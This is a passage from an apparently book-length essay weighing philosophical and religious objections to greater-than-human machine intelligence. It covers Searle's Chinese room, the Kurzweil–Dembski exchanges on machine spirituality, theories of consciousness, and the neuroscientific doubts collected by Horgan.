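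Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines that think. He says an artificial machine could think too if it had the brain's power to cause mental states, perhaps using a different chemistry. He compares this to asking whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, which is a question for experiment. But he denies that running a program could ever be sufficient by itself for thinking.

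### Is the man the right place to look?

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle also objects that the reply would count far too many things as understanding. The stomach, for example, processes information at some level of description, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

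The memorizing answer depends on the assumption that if anything inside a person understood Chinese, that person would understand it too. The philosopher Jack Copeland denies this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that parts of our brains solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. Others argue that a running program might create a separate mind. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, how tall the speaker is and what the speaker had for breakfast. The answers won't describe Searle, so if anyone understands the questions, it is somebody with a different history. This reply shows only that Searle's ignorance of Chinese leaves open whether somebody in the room understands it.

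The brain-simulator reply replaces the program that uses facts about restaurants with one that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering the questions. Searle responds by having the man operate water pipes instead of symbols. The man looks up which valves to open and close, each connection corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to produce understanding.

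People who find it obvious that water pipes can't understand Chinese will accept this argument, unlike people who think the pattern is what matters for understanding. But both groups can agree that the pipes produce the right answers. Chalmers's argument from brain emulation requires only that, because he measures intelligence by behaviour.

### The chess room

Nearly twenty years later, Searle used the argument against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that computers would soon be far more intelligent than people, and that people would move their minds onto better hardware. Searle's review, "I Married a Computer", appeared in *The New York Review of Books* in April 1999.

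One of Searle's examples was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined 200 million positions a second and, according to IBM, scored them on about 8,000 factors. Searle imagines a man who has never learned chess, alone in a room with a rule book and some symbols. The man doesn't know that the symbols stand for positions on a chessboard. If the rule book is good enough, he will win his games without understanding anything about chess. Searle concludes that Deep Blue understood nothing either.

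Kurzweil had mentioned neural networks, which do not much resemble a man following a rule book. Searle replied that a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can, so networks make no difference to the argument.

In the review, Searle assumes for the sake of argument that "computers both can and will do everything he says they can". He then distinguishes two senses of "intelligent". In the psychological sense, a person is more intelligent than a dog because of the mental processes the person can use to solve problems. Computers have no mental life, so they have no intelligence in this sense. The other sense depends on how people use and interpret a machine. In that sense, Searle thinks it "perfectly legitimate" to say that a chess computer is more intelligent than Kasparov, since it gets better results.

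Greater-than-human machine intelligence is intelligence in the second sense. Searle therefore doesn't deny the possibility assumption, and he grants it for the purposes of the review.

A defender of Searle might object that results that need human interpretation couldn't drive an intelligence explosion, because someone would have to read the machine's designs and build them. Searle's 1980 paper contains an answer. Some critics had suggested putting the computer inside a robot so that it could see and act. In reply, Searle imagined himself inside the robot, receiving symbols from a camera and returning symbols that moved its arms and legs, without knowing that they did so. He argued that this added no understanding. But the symbols would still move the arms, and similar symbols could run the equipment in a chip factory.

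### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered in a letter to *The New York Review of Books* that May. He wrote that the man is only the central processing unit, and that the understanding is spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make while following it. "I understand English," Kurzweil wrote, "but none of my neurons do." Searle replied that the man fails to understand because he cannot get from the symbols to their meanings, and neither can the whole computer.

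Searle and Kurzweil also disagreed about simulation. Searle had written that nobody expects a computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza, and that a simulated brain is no more likely to be conscious. Kurzweil replied that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza, and that he was proposing a "functionally equivalent" brain in the same sense. Searle thought this phrase hid the problem, because a pocket calculator is at least as good as he is at producing answers to sums but doesn't have the conscious thoughts he has when he works them out.

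The dispute continued in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), a book in which Searle, Dembski and other critics challenge Kurzweil. Kurzweil replied there that Searle contradicted himself by describing a machine that speaks Chinese without understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kurzweil's view that a system with the apparent ability to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". He had defended this view in his 1999 letter by arguing that a competent questioner would soon expose anything that didn't really understand.

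Kurzweil's premise that good conversation requires understanding is a claim about ability, and it is riskier for him than for Searle. If it is true, and Searle is right that programs can't understand, then programs can't hold a good conversation. Searle avoids this conclusion by rejecting Kurzweil's premise, but Kurzweil has to reject Searle's claim that programs can't understand.

### Superintelligent zombies

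Kurzweil debated David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist who shared many of Searle's doubts, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 30 November 2006. The moderator, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, said that people were fairly sure they could build intelligent programs. He asked whether these would be conscious or just "superintelligent zombies", which behave intelligently but experience nothing.

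In the transcript *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (KurzweilAI, 2006), Gelernter argues that software is separable from the machine that runs it, so he can carry out a program's instructions himself and knows what that is like. He can imagine this producing "powerful unconscious intelligence", but he sees no reason why it would create a new consciousness. He argues that nobody can do the same with a brain, because it has no separate layer of instructions to follow.

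Kurzweil replied that this was plausible only for small programs. He said a machine with as many connections as a brain, about 100 trillion, all working at once, might be conscious as a whole even though its parts were not. Gelernter answered that a single old PC could simulate any number of processors, so running them in parallel only adds speed. Kurzweil then applied the argument to brains, saying that neurons only shuffle chemicals, so if shuffling symbols can't produce understanding, it is hard to see how people understand anything.

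Gelernter said that nobody would build even a superintelligent zombie without modelling the whole range of human thought, from focused analysis to the free association that comes just before sleep. But when he asked himself whether software could simulate that range, he answered, "I don't see why not."

Near the end, Gelernter repeated Searle's point that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet, and that simulated photosynthesis is not photosynthesis. Kurzweil replied that "if you simulate creativity, you'll get real ideas out", and Brooks moved on before Gelernter could respond. Kurzweil's reply is a good argument about what machines can do. A computer can't produce water by calculating, but it can produce information such as a proof or a chip design, and a correct proof is correct whether or not its author was conscious.

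Brooks asked Gelernter what would persuade him that a digital computer was conscious, and Kurzweil what would persuade him that one couldn't be. Neither answered. Kurzweil had already said there could be no consciousness detector free of philosophical assumptions, and Gelernter said he knew of no general test. If they had been arguing about what machines can do, they could have named a task and waited to see whether a machine could do it.

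### Three levels and three degrees

People who object to the idea of conscious computers differ in what they think is missing and in how much they claim to prove. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort fourteen objections in both ways. To classify what is missing, they use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description. Level 1 is which outputs a system gives for which inputs, level 2 is the method it uses to produce those outputs, and level 3 is the physical parts that carry out the method. Rapaport's two sorting programs, for example, are the same at level 1 but different at level 2.

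They also grade each objection by its force. A degree 1 objection is a claim that consciousness depends on something other than computation, or in addition to it, but does not directly rule out a conscious computer. A degree 2 objection is a claim that building one faces serious practical obstacles, and a degree 3 objection is a claim that building one is impossible.

The argument from Gödel's theorem goes at level 1, degree 3, because on this argument conscious minds can recognize truths that no computer can derive. Objections from biological complexity go at level 3, degree 2. Processes within cells, networks of neurons and the brain as a whole depend on one another in ways that present AI does not reproduce, but this doesn't necessarily rule out conscious AI in principle.

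Integrated information theory falls at level 3, degree 3. It measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), which depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three small devices, each built from three on-off units. All three give a signal after counting eight inputs. Because their units are connected differently, the first has a rich causal structure, the second has a simpler one, and the third splits into two nearly independent pieces. The theory therefore assigns different kinds or amounts of consciousness to devices that behave identically.

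Integrated information theory also gives a Φ of zero to any system in which signals never loop back. Such a system can implement any input-output function, though it might need many more parts. So if the theory is right, an unconscious system could match any behaviour of a conscious one, including that of a genius.

Only the level 1 objections are claims that computers lack some ability. Most of these, such as the arguments of Penrose and of Landgrebe and Smith, came up earlier for other reasons, and they are no stronger when the subject is consciousness. Campero and colleagues don't assign the Chinese room to a level, because it is unclear whether Searle was attacking only programs that follow explicit rules or every kind of computation. His remarks about water pipes and neural networks suggest he meant every kind. Either way, the argument can't belong at level 1, because the room gives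 all the right answers.

### Does consciousness need a living body?

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), one of the most developed recent cases against conscious computers, the University of Sussex neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He questions the assumption that consciousness is a matter of computation. Some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, necessarily involve particular materials, so a program can model them without performing them. One step of the argument, as given in Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces an interview with Seth, is that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to simulate metabolism too.

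Seth does not claim to have proved that conscious machines are impossible, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence. He thinks people conflate the two because they are proud of both, and so expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to become conscious. In a note, he says the two are plausibly independent, both logically and under the laws of nature.

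Other researchers have questioned the biological part of Seth's argument. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes the general approach but thinks Seth relies too heavily on the theory that brains work by predicting their inputs.

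Eric Schwitzgebel, Chilson's co-author, replies more generally in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, which divides such views into two "flavors". In the first, computers lack something biological that they would need to act or function as conscious animals do. Anyone who holds this view has to identify an ability that consciousness requires and show that ordinary computers could not realistically achieve it. If frogs are conscious, for example, the view implies that computers will never be able to match a frog. Schwitzgebel grants that computers are not especially good at moving around in a complicated world, but he thinks they are improving.

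The second version holds that a computer could match the frog, or a person, and still not be conscious because it is made of the wrong material. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule this out, but he thinks its defenders have the burden of proof. Intelligent life has plausibly evolved elsewhere from other materials, and it would be odd if only creatures like us were conscious. The view also implies that consciousness makes no difference to any of the abilities we usually associate with it.

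Only the first kind could count against greater-than-human machine intelligence, and that argument doesn't depend on consciousness. If computers can't do something because they have no metabolism, that limits them whether or not consciousness also requires one. The limit would matter here only if they needed a metabolism to prove theorems or design chips.

### The task that nobody has named

To use any of these arguments against superior intelligence, a critic would have to name an intellectual task that requires consciousness or understanding and explain why it does. The task would also have to matter to a Singularity, like designing machines rather than consoling the bereaved.

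Seth makes the kind of claim a critic needs, that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. But his example is regret, which plausibly requires the ability to reason about the consequences of different choices. That makes intelligence necessary for a kind of consciousness, rather than the other way round. Gelernter can't name a task that requires consciousness either, because he defines it as private mental states "with no visible functions or consequences", and lacking such states can't make a machine fail at anything.

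Emotional conversation may be a better candidate for a task that requires consciousness. Kurzweil told the MIT audience that being funny or expressing love is the most intelligent thing people do, and a critic could argue that nobody can do it convincingly without feeling something. The critic would then have to explain why no unconscious process could produce the same words. Arguing that consciousness must have evolved because it was useful wouldn't be enough, since that would show only that animals use consciousness for the task, not that every machine must.

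A critic who finds a task that requires understanding can't use the Chinese room to show that computers will fail at it. Searle's example works only if the man can answer every question perfectly without understanding any of them. If some questions required understanding, he would get those wrong, and the people outside would notice.

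## The argument that machine spirituality is impoverished

Searle accused Kurzweil of mistaking symbol manipulation for understanding, while William Dembski objected to the word "spiritual" in the title of Kurzweil's 1999 book. Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, is one of the best-known advocates of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. He argued that a machine could have only an impoverished kind of spirituality. His argument counts against the possibility assumption only if intelligence depends on spirituality.

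### What Kurzweil meant by "spiritual"

Kurzweil used the word "spiritual" mainly for experiences in which people feel that they have gone beyond their everyday physical and mortal limits and sensed a deeper reality. He thought that a dancer at a Baptist revival and a silent Buddhist monk could both have such experiences, and that identifiable brain processes accompany them. He expected that once researchers understood these processes, people would be able to bring on the experiences at will and strengthen them, and that a mind re-created on a computer could have them too.

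Kurzweil already knew of a modest example, a device built by a small company of which he was a director. It measured a listener's brain waves and turned them into music, with harmonies that became more pleasant when the listener produced more of the waves that accompany deep relaxation. The effect reminded him of what he sometimes achieved by meditating, though he found it hard to say whether it was spiritual.

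He also described research at the University of California, San Diego, on epileptic patients who had intense mystical experiences during seizures. The researchers thought they had found a small group of nerve cells that was active at those moments, and they saw a similar response when very religious people without epilepsy looked at words and symbols from their faith. According to his spokesman, Bishop Richard Harries of Oxford thought God might well have built a capacity for faith into the human body. Harries had a point, because finding where an experience happens in the brain doesn't settle what caused it. Finding the brain cells that respond to faces, for example, doesn't show that faces are imaginary.

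Kurzweil also claimed more broadly that simply being conscious is spiritual. By that standard any conscious machine is spiritual, and the only question is whether machines will be conscious. He was more cautious about this than his book's title suggests. In *'Human' machines*, a March 1999 interview in The Christian Science Monitor, he predicted that machines would claim to have spiritual experiences and would display convincing rapture. Asking himself whether the experiences would be real, he said, "I don't give a simple answer to that in the book." He expected people to "settle it politically", because the machines would be clever enough to persuade them.

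That is a forecast about whether machines will convince people. A machine trained on thousands of human descriptions of prayer could describe prayer movingly whether or not it felt anything, so convincing an audience would be poor evidence that it did.

Some scholars of religion think Kurzweil's work was religious, though he didn't admit it. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe the "Apocalyptic AI" movement, led by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Its followers feel trapped in slow, mortal bodies and look forward to a glorious world of computation, where people who have moved their minds into machines will live alongside AIs. Geraci traces this structure to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings, including the Book of Revelation. His history may explain the forecast's appeal, but it doesn't show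 whether the forecast is true.

### A machine without a past

Dembski's reply, *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, appeared in 1999 in *First Things*, a magazine of religion and public life. A shortened version, "Kurzweil's Impoverished Spirituality", became his chapter in the 2002 book *Are We Spiritual Machines?* Dembski compares a spiritual machine to a "free prisoner", who may have some freedom but not the freedom to leave the prison.

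He starts by defining a machine as an integrated system of physical parts "whose motions and modifications entirely characterize the system". He deliberately leaves out purpose, and he includes organisms as well as artefacts. His key requirement is that nothing beyond the physical parts plays any role.

From this he derives a "replacement principle" that exchanging physically indistinguishable parts of a machine does not alter it. The principle applies to particles in the same quantum state, strands of DNA with the same sequence, identical organs and the components of a car. He argues that a machine and a perfect replica of it are identical, whatever each has been through, and that a machine therefore has no real history. Its past is an accident that "could easily have been different without altering the machine".

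The replacement principle is sound, but it concerns what a machine is like now, not its history. If a mechanic replaces every screw in a car with an identical one, the car drives as it did before, and it is still the car that somebody drove through a red light on Tuesday. An identical car that spent Tuesday in a garage did not go through the light. Even if a court lacked the evidence to tell the two cars apart, there would still be a fact about which one went through the light.

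Dembski's inference depends on two meanings of "identical". Two things can be exactly alike, as new coins are, without being the same object. He writes that a present-day forgery becomes a masterpiece of the past if it is good enough, but Vermeer did not paint a forgery of his work, even if it matches the original atom for atom.

He could answer that this fact about Vermeer is not in the canvas, and that he defines a machine by its parts. But many facts about people are not in their bodies either. Examining a woman's cells would not show that she is a widow, yet no one infers from this that she has a nonphysical part. Materialists count past events as physical, as well as present objects, so they can say that a machine's history is real even if it left no trace in the machine.

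One part of the argument is correct, namely that a machine's past can affect what it does next only through traces in its present state. If somebody erases every record of an event, the machine will behave as if the event never happened, and if somebody plants a record of a fictitious event, it will behave as if that event happened. Dembski says that machines therefore don't remember or forget, but only "access or fail to access items in storage".

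People also lose memories permanently and remember things that never happened. If a soul kept the memories that a damaged brain had lost, people would differ from machines in this respect. But we would have to learn that by studying people, because it doesn't follow from anything about exchanging parts.

Dembski also says that machines lack a "substantial form", which he defines as a principle of unity that holds a thing together and preserves its identity over time. Without one, he argues, a machine can be tinkered with endlessly and need not resemble what it used to be. A materialist can instead explain identity by the way each state of a thing grows out of the one before. The human body replaces most of its atoms over the years, but we normally consider someone the same person throughout because the changes are gradual and connected.

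This dispute matters more to Kurzweil's hopes for immortality than to his forecasts about intelligence. Moving a mind onto a computer, as he expected people to do, requires a stronger principle than Dembski's, because a computer's parts do the same job as neurons but are not identical to them. In the 1999 interview he hedged, saying that "that person, or at least a very good copy" would emerge in the machine. The difference matters to someone hoping to survive death this way, but a copy of an excellent engineer would still be an excellent engineer even if it were not the same person.

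### The axe murderer and Mother Teresa

After arguing that machines have no history, Dembski asks what "spiritual" could mean when applied to a machine. He rejects the idea that it could refer to moral virtues such as courage or self-sacrifice, because people attribute these on the basis of past actions, and he thinks a machine's past is irrelevant to what it is.

Dembski illustrates this with an axe murderer who, just before dying, has a "cerebral accident" that puts his brain into the state of Mother Teresa's at her most charitable. He asks whether the murderer, if he is a machine, is now a spiritual machine, and whether Mother Teresa would stop being one if she had the opposite accident just before her own death. Dembski takes these cases to show that it is futile to call a machine spiritual on the basis of what it has done. He argues that we repair a machine that has worked badly and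 maintain one that has worked well, but we don't call either of them a sinner or a saint. He contrasts this with Christian spiritual formation, an "arduous journey" that requires perseverance and divine grace.

The cases are disturbing because they separate what people are like from what they have done, which normally go together. A materialist can accept both that the murderer now has kind dispositions and that he has killed people. Whether to call him a saint depends on whether the word describes a person's present character or their whole life, and most people use it for a whole life. The same difficulty would arise if he had a soul, since one could imagine God swapping the contents of two souls a minute before death.

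The Christian tradition also includes a person whose spiritual state changes at the last moment. In Luke's Gospel, a criminal crucified beside Jesus asks to be remembered, and Jesus promises him paradise that same day. Dembski could fairly reply that this man repented of crimes he remembered, whereas the axe murderer with Mother Teresa's brain state would presumably remember her years in Calcutta and none of his own crimes. That difference is real, but it concerns how the later state of mind arose from the earlier one, and the states of a physical system can be connected in that way too.

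Dembski then argues that because nobody can observe a machine's future directly, calling the machine spiritual on the basis of its future can only mean that it tends to behave in certain ways. Every machine breaks down under some conditions, and he thinks this sort of spirituality is "better left to a bookie than to a priest or guru". Only the present remains, and therefore only immediate experience, whether from prayer, meditation or LSD. He says such a spirituality leaves out revelation, tradition, virtue, morality and communion with God.

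Dembski considers past, present and future one at a time, which excludes anything that consists of all three together. A music box can play a melody even though no single note is a melody. If spiritual formation is a long journey, it is also a pattern in a whole life. To show that no machine could make such a journey, Dembski would have to show that some part of it is impossible for a physical system, and his best candidate is communion with God.

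### Can God act on a machine?

In the Judeo-Christian tradition as Dembski describes it, people become aware of God because God freely chooses to make himself known. God can also refuse, or as the Bible puts it, hide his face. Dembski argues that God could not reveal himself to a machine. To do so, God would have to act on the machine and change its state, but it would then no longer be a machine, "for an aspect of the machine now transcends its physical constituents". If people are machines, any awareness they have of God would therefore have to come from themselves.

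This conclusion follows from Dembski's definition of "machine". If we define a hermit as a person who never has visitors, then nobody can visit a hermit, because a hermit who receives a visitor stops being one. But the definition doesn't prevent anyone from visiting that person. Similarly, the definition of "machine" doesn't prevent God from speaking to a computer. If that happened, Dembski would have to stop calling the computer a machine, even though its circuits would be the same.

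It isn't even clear that his definition requires us to drop the word "machine". When somebody kicks a vending machine, an outside cause changes its state, but the machine still consists entirely of physical parts, and the foot isn't one of them. Why should it be different if the outside cause is God? Dembski could answer that a foot is physical, so we can include it in a larger physical system, which we can't do with God. That is true, but then it is the larger system, and eventually the whole universe, that physical causes alone can't explain. Theists and materialists already disagree about whether God acts in the universe, and a definition of a machine can't settle that disagreement.

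Many theologians in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas would also reject the choice between an act of God and a natural cause, because they hold that God ordinarily acts through natural causes. On that view, God could freely choose to create a world in which a certain machine becomes aware of him at a certain time.

It is harder to say what would make any change in a machine count as awareness of God. God could presumably write "I am here" on a hard disk without making the disk aware of anything. The message would reveal God's presence only to someone who could understand it. Dembski's complaint therefore depends on whether machines can be conscious, a question Kurzweil avoided answering.

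### A Christian who thinks people are physical

Dembski also wrote against Nancey Murphy, a professor of theology at Fuller Seminary and a Christian who denies that people have immortal souls that can exist apart from their bodies. As Dembski reports her view, God made people as purely physical creatures, and they are immortal only in the sense that God will resurrect them. She argues that Christianity took the division between body and soul from the Greeks and that it has no proper basis in the Old Testament, that Descartes failed to explain how a separate soul could interact with a body, and that neuroscience leaves no doubt that people have no such soul.

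In the First Things essay, Dembski says that Kurzweil "spiritualizes the material" while Murphy "materializes the spiritual", and that both end up with spiritual machines. If people are physical systems, they are machines by his definition. He argues that their creation and resurrection by God would then make no difference to how they work, because "machines don't care how or by whom they were created".

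The argument should trouble Murphy more than Kurzweil. Nothing Kurzweil promised depends on his machines communing with a transcendent God, but a Christian theologian could not accept that people never do. Murphy can still answer the argument, because what a thing consists of is a separate question from what can act on it. She can hold that a human being consists only of matter and that God can act on that matter. Such a person would be purely physical but, by Dembski's definition, not a machine. Dembski treats "purely physical" and "machine" as equivalent without arguing that they are.

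His point about history is harder for her to avoid. If the resurrected person is a new body exactly like the old one, then God could make two such bodies, and they couldn't both be the person who died. Murphy therefore needs some link between the old body and the new one beyond resemblance. In ordinary life gradual physical change provides that link, but death and decay break it. People who believe in a soul can answer that the soul survives the gap. This is a serious difficulty for a physical account of the resurrection, but it has no bearing on whether a physical brain can be intelligent.

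### The separate claim that people are not machines

All this supposes, for the sake of argument, that people might be machines. In the second half of the essay, Dembski argues that they are not. The two arguments are independent. Someone could agree that machine spirituality is impoverished and conclude that human spirituality is too, or could believe that people have souls but reject everything Dembski says about machines and history.

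Dembski argues against materialism on the grounds that nobody has completely explained behaviour, intention and emotion in terms of neural processes. Researchers have found correlations, but these don't establish causation. One person may hear a remark as an insult and get angry, while another hears the same remark as a joke and laughs. Dembski says that any explanation of the difference has to mention what the remark meant to each of them, and that an account which mixes brain activity with meanings is no longer materialist. He also cites people who thought well despite badly damaged brains, and some tasks that computers could not do in 1999.

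A materialist would reply that the two listeners have different brains, shaped by different lives, and that talk of meaning is a convenient way to describe those differences. Dembski points out that the materialist has only promised an explanation. But the lack of a complete explanation is not evidence that none exists.

Dembski rejects Descartes's division of the world into matter and spirit, which Descartes couldn't then connect. He thinks Descartes and the materialists both wrongly treated matter as basic. In his view, matter is an abstraction, what remains after one ignores everything particular about a thing. He holds that the real world consists of whole things, and that principles such as intelligent agency and divine providence govern them alongside physical laws. He calls this a problem of ontology, the study of what exists, rather than of science. He ends by agreeing with the psychologist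 William James that neither experiment nor reasoning will ever settle it.

If James was right, nobody can reliably use the debate to predict what machines will do. Yet Dembski drew conclusions from it about what machines can do. When an interviewer asked him in Evangelicals Now's *Creation questions* (2003) whether an age of spiritual machines would ever come, he called it "a pipe dream". He said there was no evidence that consciousness, intelligence or conceptual understanding had anything to do with computation. He treats intelligence and consciousness together, which could challenge the possibility assumption, at least for computers, but the argument about impoverished spirituality does not support that challenge.

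### Kurzweil's machines and Dembski's first person

Kurzweil (2005), in a chapter reposted as *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, answered that Dembski "has an outdated understanding of the concept of 'machine'". Nineteenth-century automatons, with their hundreds or thousands of parts, were predictable and had no longing for freedom. Kurzweil conceded that much the same was true of the machines of 2005, with their billions of parts, but he thought it need not be true of a machine with millions of billions of interacting parts, like the brain. He also denied that material systems have to be predictable, because programs can use random numbers and everything material results from enormous numbers of quantum events.

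He proposed calling his view "capability patternism". It holds that the brain consists of patterns of matter and energy, and that engineers can understand these patterns and re-create what they do. By "capability" he meant everything people do in dealing with the world, including responding to one another's emotions.

This reply does not answer the argument about spirituality. Dembski's definition does not depend on how many parts a machine has or whether it is predictable, and it deliberately includes organisms. If a machine with a thousand parts has no history and cannot hear from God, adding a quadrillion more parts won't change that. Kurzweil would have done better to question the inference from identical parts to a missing past.

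The remark about predictability also misreads Dembski. He had already said in *The Primacy of the First Person*, in July 2002, that he meant materialism is predictable as a philosophy, because it limits in advance which answers a materialist can accept. He accepted that material systems can be complex and surprising.

Dembski's rejoinder mainly addresses Kurzweil's claim that we never touch matter directly but do experience the patterns underlying things. Dembski asks who "we" are. If a mind is only a pattern, as Kurzweil believed, then there are only patterns interpreting other patterns, and nobody is left to experience them. He thinks a pattern does not interpret itself, and that a first person, the "I" with a point of view, makes sense of it.

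Dembski compares the brain to a book. A book informs only when someone with the right background reads it, and a brain "thinks" only when an intelligence connected to it interacts with it. The comparison allows for the varying effects of brain damage, since a water-stained book can still be readable but tearing out one crucial page can ruin its sense. Kurzweil had joked that if some extra-material stuff really enhanced intelligence, he would like to know where he could get some. Dembski answers that Kurzweil already has it, because it is the "I" that wants some.

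Searle also held that symbols mean nothing by themselves, but he thought a living brain was enough to supply the meaning. Dembski thinks even the brain needs an interpreter. But if every pattern needs an interpreter, then the interpreter's own thoughts need one too, and so on forever, unless something can make sense of its own thoughts without help. Dembski stops the regress at the first person, which he calls irreducible. A materialist will ask why it can't stop at the brain. Dembski would reply that we know the first person from our own experience, whereas nobody has ever seen how a pattern could have a point of view.

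In ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), Dembski asked Kurzweil what grounds the first-person perspective in computation. Kurzweil replied that a human intelligence is more than a loose association of processes and has a coherent, though imperfect, organization. But a well-run railway also has a coherent organization. Kurzweil did not explain how organization produces a first-person perspective, so this part of Dembski's challenge still stands.

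Dembski also argued that matching every state of a brain to a state of a computer wouldn't show that the two have the same capacities, any more than matching spoken words to written ones explains how people communicate. Mozart and his contemporary Muzio Clementi could each in principle have written down anything the other composed, but Mozart was a much better composer.

The comparison is a good objection to the view that powerful hardware is enough. It fails against a computer whose states follow one another as the brain's do and produce the same hand movements. A computer that matched Mozart's brain in this way would write what Mozart would have written, unless something nonphysical had been guiding his brain. In that case, some of his neurons must have behaved in ways that their physical surroundings can't explain. Biologists could test this claim, and Kurzweil says that few serious observers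 have proposed anything of the kind. A mind that only reads the brain, as a person reads a book, would not affect the neurons and so would make no difference to the music.

Dembski allowed that machines might acquire human thought, as Kurzweil expected. He wrote that he would be "terribly disappointed" if they did, but that he wasn't worried about it.

### Other religious objections

Turing's 1950 paper describes a much more direct religious argument, which he calls the theological objection. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but not to animals or machines, so no animal or machine can think. Unlike Dembski's argument about spirituality, this one sets a limit on what machines can do.

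Turing accepted no part of the theological objection but replied to it in theological terms. He thought it seriously restricted God's omnipotence. God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, perhaps with a better brain to serve it, and he could do the same for a machine. People who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children. Both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing said that theological arguments did not much impress him, and recalled that people had once quoted the Bible against Copernicus.

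His reply also shows that Dembski's definition is of little help to a critic of AI. Dembski would say that a computer with a soul is no longer a machine, but if an engineer built one, it would think just as well whatever it was called.

The Imago Dei objection, based on the doctrine that God made humans in his own image, is also about ability. Anissimov and Mijic answer that psychology and common sense show many shortcomings in human intelligence, and that some people have more of them than others. This is a strong reply because the doctrine applies to everybody. If being in God's image meant having the highest possible intelligence, nobody could be cleverer than anybody else. Christians have also traditionally believed in angels, which are created minds superior to human ones.

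The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two of its departments, takes a more careful position. It describes intelligence as an essential aspect of how God created humans in his image. According to LaPresse (2025), the note says AI can perform certain tasks "with incredible speed and efficiency", but describes its computational abilities as only a fraction of what the human mind can do. It also says AI cannot replicate moral discernment or the capacity for authentic relationships, among other things.

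These claims are about ability, but they do not rule out greater-than-human machine intelligence. A machine could design better computers than any engineer without being anyone's friend. The claim about moral discernment is easier to test if it concerns the quality of moral judgements. If it means that only a person can truly discern right from wrong, however good a machine's advice, it is a claim about what a person is, and no performance by a machine could refute it.

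According to the Italian news agency 9colonne, the note also warns people not to regard AI as a person, deify it or use it to replace human interaction, and says they should use it only as a complement to human intelligence. Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. *A pope's prompt* (Angelus News, 2026) describes the encyclical as a theological warning at a time when the technology threatens to upend daily life, and such a warning makes sense only if the technology can do a lot.

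In a series that Mind Matters (2024) summarized, Dembski also compares the excitement about AI to the Tower of Babel, and sees claims for computers that think like people as the modern equivalent of ancient idols. Part of the complaint against idols in the Psalms is that they have mouths but cannot speak. That complaint would not apply to a machine that can speak, though worshipping it might still be wrong for other reasons.

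Criticism also comes from outside Christianity. Geraci and Robinson mention Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who criticizes the promises of a posthuman future from a Jewish perspective. She objects to what the promoters of such a future hope for, which doesn't show that it is impossible.

The Dalai Lama discussed machine minds with scientists in a conversation published in *Gentle Bridges* (1992). In the Buddhist view he described, consciousness continues from earlier consciousness rather than arising from matter, and a body gives it a place to reside. He said he could not rule out that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer if the physical conditions and the karma were right. He rejects materialism as firmly as Dembski does but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about machines. The claim that matter cannot produce a mind therefore does not imply that a machine cannot have one.

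### Does intelligence depend on spirituality?

A defender of greater-than-human machine intelligence only has to show that a machine can be capable without being spiritual, which doesn't require answering Dembski's question about God and machines. This is easy to show for many tasks. Calculators can do arithmetic, for example, and nobody thinks they are spiritual.

A critic could cite the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who said that the goddess Namagiri revealed formulas to him in dreams. If she did, his mathematical ability depended on a relation to the divine. But mathematicians can check a formula without knowing where it came from, and some have found comparable formulas without claiming divine help. The critic would have to name results that only inspired minds can reach and explain why no search or calculation could find them.

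Defenders of spiritual machines have a much harder job. They can answer the claim that machines lack a history by pointing out that exchanging identical parts doesn't change the past. They can also reply that divine action is ruled out only by a definition. But they would still have to explain how a physical system could have a first-person point of view, so that there would be somebody for God to address. If by "spiritual" they mean communion with God, as Dembski does, they also need a God who is willing to speak to machines, which engineering cannot provide.

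## Brain science and the claim that minds are too poorly understood

Dembski saw the lack of a complete explanation of thought as a sign that the mind is more than the brain. Neuroscientists who doubt the Singularity usually accept that the brain does the thinking, but they don't expect anyone to copy, improve or replace it before somebody finds out how it works.

### The neural code

The science journalist John Horgan collected such doubts in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for work on how sea slugs form memories, said that "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind. Gerald Edelman, another Nobel laureate, said that every brain is unique and constantly changing, so the same stimulus never produces the same set of signals twice.

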